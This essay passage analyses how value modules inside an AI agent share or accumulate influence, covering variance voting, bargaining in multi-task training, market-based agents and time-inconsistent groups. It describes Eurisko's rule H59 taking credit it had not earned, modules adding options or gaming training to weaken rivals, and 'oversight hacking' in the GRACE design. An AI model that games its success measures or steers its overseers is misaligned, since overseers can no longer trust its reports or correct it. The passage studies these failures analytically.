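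Vote budgets refill at the start of each episode, so A's advantage ends with the episode unless A uses it to change the rules, as a module with borrowed seats could. But if a designer treated an agent's whole working life as one episode, a module that ran out of votes in the first week would have no say after that.

### Variance voting and options that nobody wants

Nash voting fails to compromise because the voters are strategic. Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, variance voting, removes the strategy by calculating each theory's votes from its scores. In state s, the agent takes the action a with the highest total of

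Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s,a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

added up over the theories. Cᵢ is the credence in theory i. Qᵢ(s,a) is the total score that theory i can expect if the agent takes action a and then continues with its actual policy, including decisions that go against the theory. μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the actions available in that state. The last term, σᵢ, measures how much the theory's scores usually differ between actions:

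σᵢ² = the average of (Qᵢ(s,a) − μᵢ(s))² over all actions and over the states the agent visits

Dividing by σᵢ puts the theories on a common scale, so multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten has no effect. Because σᵢ is an average over many states, a theory still has a stronger vote when more than usual is at stake for it.

Ecoffet and Lehman derive this rule from Nash voting by requiring honest votes. They assume that a theory's votes can only be a shifted and scaled version of its true scores, that each vote uses up its square from the budget, and that the sequence of states is fixed. The shift doesn't affect which action wins, so the best shift is the one that uses the least budget, which is to subtract the average. The best scale is then the largest the budget allows, which amounts to dividing by σᵢ.

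In the trolley grids, variance voting responded to the stakes even with a single decision, and it chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close. Its weakness appeared in a grid with a third action, which triggered a "doomsday" worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological theory. The agent never chose this action, but adding it often changed the decision from redirecting the trolley to doing nothing, the better option under the deontological theory.

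For a simplified estimate of the effect, suppose that the agent makes only this one choice and that X is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10. Without the doomsday action, σ is about 2.6 for the utilitarian theory and 0.5 for the deontological one. Adding the action raises these to about 140 and 4.5, which makes the utilitarian vote for saving lives 54 times weaker but the deontological vote against redirecting only nine times weaker. The table shows the credence that the utilitarian theory needs for the agent to redirect the trolley. In the last column, the third action scores −300 for the utilitarian theory but −0.5 for the deontological one.

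| People on the track | No third action | Doomsday for both | Disaster for utilitarianism only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% | over 99% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% | 99% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% | 97% |

A module that can add options could therefore weaken a rival by adding one that is terrible for the rival and middling for itself. This is a form of agenda control, and it works even if the option doesn't win, provided the option is available often enough to raise the rival's σ. The effect lasts as long as the option stays available, and it doesn't use up any budget.

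The agent could ignore any option that every theory ranks below some other option, which would remove the doomsday action here. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory might favour doomsday. Even if the agent had very little credence in that theory, the action would have to go back on the list, and this could change which of the other two theories wins. Nash voting avoids this problem because theories don't have to use votes against an action that none of them supports.

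### Adding up what each module expects

If each σᵢ stops changing, variance voting just adds up the theories' scores with fixed weights. Russell and Zimdars (2003) studied agents of this kind in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each subagent has its own reward and learns how much of it to expect from each action. A central arbitrator adds up these estimates and takes the action with the highest total.

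Russell and Zimdars found that the result depends on how the subagents learn. The agent can learn the best policy if each subagent uses Sarsa, which estimates future rewards from what the agent actually does next. With Q-learning, another common method, the agent performs worse because each subagent estimates future rewards as if the agent will do whatever is best for that subagent from then on.

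Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrated the problem in a grid where the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Suppose the push scores 6 under the utilitarian theory, while under the deontological theory the push scores −8 and the lie scores −1. The agent adds these scores without weights.

| | Utilitarian estimate | Deontological estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, with Q-learning | 6 | −1 | 5 |
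| Push, after lying | 6 | −8 | −2 |
| Lie, with Sarsa | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With Q-learning, the agent lies because the utilitarian estimate of the lie's value is calculated as if a push will follow. The deontological theory then outvotes the push, so the lie achieves nothing. With Sarsa, the utilitarian estimate falls to zero as the agent learns that no push will follow, and the agent doesn't lie. In the experiment, the agent often lied with Q-learning, but almost never with variance voting based on Sarsa.

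Q-learning gives a module extra influence over early steps because it overestimates how much the module will control later ones. This mistake could have permanent effects if an early step is irreversible. Sarsa corrects the overestimate without requiring the modules to bargain or predict each other's votes.

### An agent that settles bets as it moves

Weights can also change while the agent is acting. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested an agent that follows Critch and Russell's rule of giving more weight to whichever party better predicts what the agent observes. The agent served two parties, called principals, and moved around a simulated frozen lake with two goals. Principal 1 valued only goal 1 and believed every move would go as intended. Principal 2 valued only goal 2 and believed the agent would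 slip on one move in five.

In the first test, the ice was never slippery. The agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 at the ninth frame, after eight successful moves. Principal 1 had given each success a probability of 1 and Principal 2 a probability of 0.8, so each success multiplied the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 1.25. After eight successes, the ratio was about six times its starting value.

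In the second test, the ice was slippery and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had given a slip a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero, and the agent went to goal 2. Later observations could only multiply that weight, so none could have restored it. If Principal 1 had given a slip a probability of just 0.01, its relative weight would have fallen by a factor of 20, and about 14 successful moves would have undone the loss. A module can therefore avoid sudden and permanent exclusion by never being completely certain.

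Desai and colleagues also asked when the losing party would notice that it was losing. From each point on the agent's path, they simulated 100 continuations based on that party's beliefs about the world. In the first test, Principal 2 would have expected a good chance of reaching its goal until the agent turned, when its expected reward fell sharply, so a party in this position gets little warning before it loses influence. In the second test, Principal 1 would have known immediately.

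These tests show that the program carries out the rule as intended, but they can't show whether value modules would agree to such a rule, because the researchers chose both the principals' beliefs and how the weights changed.

### Bargaining over each change to a network

Objectives can also compete while a network is learning. When one network learns several tasks, each task has a gradient, which shows how changing the network's parameters would affect its performance on that task. Training usually adds the gradients and adjusts the parameters slightly in the combined direction. If one gradient is much larger than the rest, its task largely determines what the network learns.

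Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, replaced the sum with a bargain. The players are the tasks, an agreement is a change of limited size to the network, and the disagreement point is no change. Each player's utility is the improvement that the change should bring to its task. The best direction is a weighted sum of the gradients g₁, g₂ and so on, with positive weights α₁, α₂ and so on that satisfy

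gᵢ · (α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …) = 1/αᵢ for every task i

For example, suppose two tasks have gradients at right angles, one ten times as long as the other. The table compares changes of length 1.

| Method | Improvement in task 1 | Improvement in task 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | 9.95 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Nash bargain | 7.07 | 0.71 | 5.00 |

Under the bargain, task 2 improves seven times as fast, while task 1 slows by less than a third. With two tasks, the method is equivalent to scaling both gradients to the same length before adding them. As in the donor's bargain, rescaling a task's losses doesn't change the result.

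Navon and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to learn ten tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a window.

| Training method | Average success rate | Seconds per episode |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 0.90 | not reported |
| One shared model, standard training | 0.49 | 7.3 |
| One shared model, bargaining at every step | 0.91 | 40.7 |
| One shared model, new bargain every 100 steps | 0.87 | 7.9 |

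Protecting the weaker tasks improved the average, though bargaining at every step took more than five times as long as standard training. A task with a small gradient can also dominate. Another method, MGDA, favours the task with the smallest gradient, and in a test with indoor scenes it did well at judging the angles of surfaces but poorly at the other two tasks.

The disagreement point matters here too. The network stays unchanged unless all the tasks agree, so each small change must improve every task, at least approximately. This prevents one task from advancing at another's expense, but it doesn't correct an existing lead. If the network already performs well on task 1 and badly on task 2, the next bargain starts from that gap. Training stops making progress once no small change would improve every task, even if some tasks are still far behind. Vetoes among subagents preserve starting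 advantages in much the same way.

Designers can also give tasks unequal influence. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) raises each task's gain to the power of a chosen weight, just as the moral version of Nash bargaining uses credences as exponents. If two gradients are at right angles and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the network moves three times as far in the first direction as in the second.

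More recent work applies bargaining to parts of a network. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) treats each expert as a player when combining the experts' parameters. Experts are the many smaller networks inside a model that uses only some of them for each input. The paper also notes that players in a bargain may try to improve their own disagreement point. They can't do this in Navon and colleagues' method, because the training program fixes that point and calculates each task's gradient from its losses. A module that could influence its own training data would have more opportunity to affect the bargain.

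### Programs whose parts compete for credit

One of the clearest cases of a part gaining status it hadn't earned comes from an older kind of program, described in *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983). The program followed rules of thumb to look for new ideas in fields such as mathematics and designing fleets for a war game, and it could write new rules and change old ones. Each rule had a score called Worth, up to about 1,000, which reflected how useful it had been. Other things being equal, the program preferred rules with higher scores.

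One of the first rules that Eurisko wrote, H59, soon reached a score of 999. Lenat couldn't see why until he watched it run. Whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it got credit for other rules' work without contributing anything.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the rules could change any part of the program, including any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small amount of code that the rules could not change. Eurisko also wrote a rule for deleting every rule it had written itself. This rule was among the first it deleted, which ended the problem.

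The program rewarded whatever raised a rule's score, and H59 happened to raise its score without doing useful work. It didn't need a plan, or even a goal of its own. A value module could likewise gain influence through a flaw in how the agent measures success, rather than by bargaining.

Systems that pay their parts in money make this kind of cheating harder. Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, introduced Hayek, a program in which many simple agents bid for the right to act. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* explains that the highest bidder "owns" the world, pays its bid to the previous owner, and can then act. The owner collects any reward from its action, and the next buyer pays it for the state in which it leaves the world.

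Suppose three agents in turn buy the world for 20, 50 and 80, and the third then earns a reward of 100. Their profits are 30, 30 and 20, so even the first agent earns something for making the later success possible. An agent that does nothing would have to outbid the third agent, for example by paying 81. It would then sell the unchanged world to the third agent for 80, losing 1, and would run out of money if it kept doing this.

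Two rules make this work. According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the conservation of credit, so that payments only move money between agents, and Baum then enforced property rights more strictly. H59's trick would fail under these rules, because an agent can't get a share of a discovery by adding its name. The rules still need protection, because an agent that could edit its own balance could give itself money, as H59 gave itself credit.

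In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), Baum reported that Hayek solved harder planning puzzles with stacks of blocks than any earlier learning program. *Economy of Minds* (2026) uses copies of a language model, each with different instructions, in place of Hayek's simple agents. The copies bid for control at each step, and payments pass back along the chain of actions that led to a reward. Between episodes, the system replaces bankrupt agents and creates new variants of wealthy ones, so a successful agent's methods gain influence over what the system does later.

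Such a concentration of wealth can be useful, because the agents in these systems share the same values and differ in method. They all earn money from the same reward, so a rich agent has usually helped to produce it. An agent that bought control and used it badly would lose money, and better agents could replace it.

Value modules in such a market would also spend money to get the outcomes they prefer. Suppose a module earned 1,000 units through useful work and then bought control of 100 decisions, losing 10 units on each to get the outcomes it ranked highest. The market would have conserved money, and every bad purchase would have reduced the module's wealth, but the module would still have controlled all 100 decisions. As with bought votes, its control would last only as long as its money, unless it changed the rules before the money ran out.

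## Rules that keep shares fixed, and what they cost

A designer could try to keep any module from building up control by stopping influence from moving between modules at all. Each module would get a share for every decision and could not lend, bet, sell or save it. The argument against such rules has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Modules differ in patience, in beliefs, or in how much each decision matters to them.
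2. When they differ, some deals across time leave every module better off by its own ranking.
3. Those deals move influence between modules.
4. An agent that forbids them therefore gives up gains that all its modules would accept.

### How far the argument holds

Premise 1 is true of most agents, but not all. Suppose the donor divides 100 units between deworming and soup kitchens every year, and her two modules are equally patient and value every unit equally. No loan between years can improve on a 60–40 split in each. Lloyd also assumes there are no differences in belief. Differences in stakes are harder to avoid, because two moral theories will rarely give a choice of career and a choice of dinner the same relative importance.

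Premise 2 holds whenever two modules would trade present influence for future influence at different rates. Suppose one unit now is worth three later units to module 1, but only one later unit to module 2. If module 2 gives module 1 a unit now and gets two back later, each gains the equivalent of one later unit. But with three modules, a deal may help only the two that make it, and Riker and Brams showed that a series of such deals can leave everyone worse off. If the modules differ in their beliefs, a deal may benefit each one only according to its own forecast, as with the cake bet.

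Premise 3 is true almost by definition, but influence can move without any module gaining control. In Lloyd's loan, theory 1 directs all the money in the first period and theory 2 directs all of it in the second, so each still directs half of the total. A module gradually gains control when deals keep moving influence toward it. This happens when there is a lasting difference in patience, because the impatient module is always the borrower, or in forecasting skill. Stakes that rise and fall from one decision to the next usually don't have this effect, unless a single deal covers all later decisions, as in Dai's case.

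The conclusion therefore applies to a complete ban, but a designer could forbid only the deals that build up control. The gains that a ban prevents also vary in size. Lloyd's loan raises each theory's score by almost half, while Casella's storable votes raise a committee member's expected utility by only about 12%.

### One decision at a time, or all at once

The parliament has a version of this problem too. Suppose it has three modules, A, B and C, and any two of them form a majority. They vote on three proposals in separate sessions. Each proposal gives 1 point to two modules and takes 3 points from the third, which is a different module each time. All three proposals pass, so every module ends with −1, when it would have had 0 if the parliament had rejected them all.

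According to Newberry and Ord, separate sessions can go wrong like this because each theory's number of delegates depends only on the agent's credence in it. A theory gets no extra delegates for a decision that matters more to it than others do. Delegates could correct for this by conceding one matter in return for another, but only if both come up in the same session. Newberry and Ord think this weakness is closely linked to the parliament's resistance to fanaticism. The rule that stops a theory from gaining delegates by treating everything as urgent also stops it from gaining them when something really is urgent.

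The loss shrinks as each session covers more decisions, and it disappears if a single session covers everything, but that session would be unworkable. A parliament might manage the 1,024 combinations that ten yes-or-no decisions allow, but a complete plan also has to cover whatever the agent might learn about ethics along the way. If new evidence raises or lowers a credence after every decision, the plan must include a choice for each possible history, and there are about 10^308 possible plans.

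A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* suggested that delegates negotiate one rule for all decisions before they know which ones will come up. Another participant agreed, citing a proof they had written with Ord and William MacAskill that similar procedures produce circular rankings if they are used after the options are known. Such a rule would recover the lost trades, but the delegates would have to consider every decision that might arise, which is no easier than holding a single session for everything.

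Newberry and Ord settle for using common sense to decide when to convene the parliament. They would convene it for decisions with real moral stakes and fairly clear options, and accept that it will miss some trades between sessions.

### Groups whose members differ in patience

Differences in patience can make a group reverse its plans even when nobody wants to trade. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, who choose by adding up their utilities. Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. If they can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, the totals are 20 and 19.5, so they take the 10. If both rewards are a day further off, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15, but when the day comes they will take the 10 instead.

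Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem isn't limited to adding up utilities. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- All members of the group judge the same stream of outcomes c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on.
- Member i values the stream at δᵢu(c₁) + δᵢ²u(c₂) + δᵢ³u(c₃) + …, where δᵢ is between 0 and 1. The function u is smooth and increasing, and may differ between members.
- The group ranks streams by a smooth utility function of its own.
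- If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two streams doesn't change if the same outcome is added to the start of both, or if an outcome they share in some period is replaced in both.

The last condition is Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency. Under these assumptions, the group's discount factor must equal that of one of its members. If no two members have the same discount factor, that member is a dictator, meaning the group always ranks streams as that member does.

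An extreme case shows why an average discount factor fails. Suppose one member cares only about the first period, another cares equally about all periods, and the group uses their average discount factor, one half. A change adds 1 unit in the first period, takes away 6 in the second and adds 6 in the third. Each member counts this as a gain of 1. The group counts it as 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and rejects it, although both members want it. The theorem applies only to more than two periods, because with two the average would work.

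Voting doesn't avoid the conflict. If at least three members have the same u and no majority shares a discount factor, majority voting ranks some streams in a cycle. Both results also appear in the published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015). They fit value modules better than most results about markets do, because the modules of one agent face the same stream of outcomes. In an early abstract, *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv themselves conclude that a decision-maker with several "personalities" must be inconsistent over time.

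Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that this definition of consistency assumes too much. It requires the group to rank future streams in the same way at every date. Without that requirement, a group that adds up utilities can keep to its plans and still have no dictator. But if member i starts with weight wᵢ, its weight after t periods must be proportional to

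wᵢ × δᵢ^t

If two modules start with equal weights and have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the patient module's share of the weight grows exactly as its share of the wealth did in the earlier saving example, reaching 98% after 100 periods. An agent that adds up its modules' values therefore either keeps their weights fixed and sometimes reverses its plans, or sticks to its plans and gradually comes under the control of its most patient module.

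*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) shows another way to avoid a dictator when the choices are gambles about when a reward will arrive. A group can then respect unanimity and use the same ranking at every date without a dictator, if its ranking can be more complex than ordinary discounting.

Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which participants chose payoffs for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants were more impatient about immediate rewards than about later ones, and fewer than 2% were consistent. Millner and Heal point out that the participants could never revise a plan. The experiment shows that people don't apply a single discount factor to a mixed group, but not that they would overturn their earlier decisions.

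### Who should pay for past spending?

Millner and Heal defend shifting weights with a story about twins who inherit a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner gives them equal shares and leaves. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her money and Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner who always gives the twins equal weight would now take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair.

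They are less sure about a country that discovers oil and lets each generation decide how much to extract. Fixed weights seem to describe that case more realistically, because earlier and later generations have no vote.

Modules present throughout the agent's life resemble the twins, while a theory the agent comes to believe later is more like a new generation. The case for Bertha also depends partly on Ada having enjoyed her money, and a module probably can't enjoy anything or deserve its savings. Fixed weights still face a practical objection, because a module that expects to lose its savings has little reason to save.

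*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* illustrates a drawback of fixed weights with an agent that can work or play each day. One module gets 0.5 from each day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. Another gets 0.3 from each day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. With equal weights, the agent values always playing at 1.00, always working at 3.00, and playing for one day and then always working at 3.20. So it plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it makes the same calculation, so it plays every day and never works.

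Only the work module loses from this, because playing every day is the play module's favourite plan. The work module's loss counts as a loss for the agent only if the two modules' scores share a common scale. This is therefore a weaker objection to fixed shares than a series of decisions that every module dislikes.

The agent would keep to its plan if it multiplied each module's weight by that module's discount factor after every day. But after ten days, the play module would have less than 0.3% of the work module's weight. The paper therefore suggests two compromises. The agent could reset the weights every N days, in which case it would play one day in N. Or it could calculate each day's weights as

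η × (yesterday's weight, adjusted for patience) + (1 − η) × (original weight)

where η is a number from 0 to 1. If η is 0.9 and the agent scales the weights so that the work module's stays at 1, the play module's weight falls towards 0.2 but never reaches zero.

The paper estimates how much value is lost by renewing the weights in a version where the agent gradually comes to value only occasional play. By the first day's standards, the plan is worth 3.200 if the agent never renews the original weights, 3.105 (3% less) if it renews them gradually (η = 0.9), and 2.635 if it starts afresh every day.

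### What five protective rules block

A designer could also let modules make deals but limit what the deals can do.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Unused votes expire | Hoarding votes | Saving votes for more important decisions |
| No borrowing | Long debts and borrowed majorities | Loans that help both sides |
| Guaranteed minimum share | A module losing its whole share | Full response to new moral evidence |
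| Shares reset to current credence | Permanent sales and debts | Trades between sessions |
| Supermajority to remove a module | Expulsion by a bare majority | Removals that a minority opposes |

Expiring votes prevent a module from saving enough votes to force a rule change. They don't stop modules from swapping votes on matters they decide together, so one module can still collect a majority on most of them. A ban on borrowing prevents a patient module from gaining influence by lending to the others, but it can still outlast them by saving if the agent gets no new income.

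Nobody seems to have studied guaranteed shares or removal thresholds for value modules, but arithmetic shows some of their limits. Under majority rule, a minimum number of seats doesn't guarantee any influence. If A has 51 seats, B has no influence with 35. To keep any one of three modules from reaching 51, each would need at least 25 seats, more than C has at the start. A minimum also rewards a theory for splitting into variants. If every module is guaranteed five seats, a theory split into ten variants gets at least 50, however little the agent believes it.

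A minimum works better when each module spends its own money, because it still leaves room for large loans. Suppose the impatient module in the earlier lending example has an income of 50 units a period and must keep at least 20. At 1% interest, it can still borrow about 3,000 units, or 60 times its income per period, since interest on that debt would use up the other 30 units.

Resetting shares to current credence prevents more than any other rule in the table. It cancels old debts and seats gained through trades, and it lets a theory regain influence when the agent finds new evidence for it. But it doesn't stop modules from forming the same alliance in every session or steering what the agent learns, and a majority can still build a successor without its rivals. The reset also limits trade between sessions. A designer can partly make up for this by putting several related decisions in each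 session, since modules can still trade within it.

A supermajority rule may protect only the larger modules, which are least at risk. If removing a module from the 45/35/20 parliament takes two thirds of the votes, A and B are safe, because the other modules have only 55 votes against A and 65 against B. But A and B together have 80 votes, enough to remove C unless the threshold is above 80. A module with five seats would be safe only with a threshold above 95. Such a high threshold may do little harm if shares follow credence, since a theory the agent no longer believes will lose its seats anyway. The rule would also have to cover successors, which are hard to define.

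### Can a designer simply stipulate what delegates believe?

Defenders of the parliament can reply that its delegates are imaginary, so a theorist can make them as ignorant, honest or simple as necessary. Newberry and Ord do this with their pretend lottery, and they suggest the same approach could deal with voters who misreport their preferences, a problem in most voting systems.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed going further and adding dummy bills that the agent would never carry out. Suppose the agent faces only one choice. Delegates for the slightly more probable theory mildly prefer an option that the rival theory's delegates consider terrible, and the rival delegates have nothing to offer in exchange. If all the delegates believed they were also voting on other bills, the rival delegates could give way on those and win the real choice, though their concessions would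 be worth nothing to the other side.

This is reasonable if the parliament is only a one-time calculation. A person can ask what ignorant and honest delegates would agree to, then judge the method by whether its answers seem sensible. Another participant wanted delegates to be as impersonal as possible, with no pleading, loyalty or deceit, because these features of real parliaments make the reasoning harder without helping explain how to act under moral uncertainty.

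The reply fails if the modules learn from results. Suppose C is a trained network with 20 of the 100 votes, and it always votes for its favourite. Under a real lottery, C would have about a 1% chance of losing twenty times in a row. If the option with the most votes always wins and the other modules never support C's favourite, C loses every time. Training will then favour any votes that work better, such as joining B against A. This can happen even if the network remembers nothing between sessions and has no beliefs about lotteries. Training would also discourage a module from accepting concessions on dummy bills, because those concessions never bring it any reward.

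It is easier to make delegates honest than to keep them from knowing that the lottery is pretend. Variance voting, for example, gives theories no way to vote strategically. Delegates' ignorance would be especially hard to guarantee if they were played by language models, because the models' training data might include published explanations of the lottery.

### Modules with fixed jobs

A designer can avoid shares by giving each module a different job. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent with three parts. The Moral Module uses explicit rules to work out which types of action are permissible. The Decision-Making Module, which can be an existing AI agent, chooses the most useful action of a permitted type. The Guard then checks whether the action is of a permitted type and blocks it if it isn't. None of the parts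 has votes or money to lend, bet or sell.

A Moral Advisor outside the agent, such as a person or a committee, can correct the rules and has the final say. In one example, a patient tells an AI therapist that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The only rule that applies keeps the patient's location private, so the therapist does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the danger, and the Moral Module adds a rule requiring the therapist to report such danger, which takes priority over privacy.

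In the next case, the patient also asks the therapist not to intervene. The rule about reporting danger now conflicts with a rule about following the patient's wishes, and neither has priority. The Moral Module permits both actions and leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module. Gaps in the ranking of rules therefore give that module influence over moral questions, even though its job is only to find the most useful action.

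Fixed jobs also prevent useful compromises. The Decision-Making Module can't give up something it values little in return for permission to do something it values highly. If one rule has priority over another, it wins even when it matters very little in that case and the other matters a great deal, unless the advisor adds an exception.

Under the working definition of lasting control, the advisor has control from the start, so this design fixes in advance who has control rather than preventing it. The Decision-Making Module might still gain influence indirectly, because its actions affect what the advisor sees and corrects. Jahn and colleagues list "oversight hacking" among the risks researchers could test for. Early versions of the design exist for reinforcement learning and for language models, but Jahn and colleagues haven't yet measured how reliably the full design follows its rules or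 how much performance it loses by doing so.
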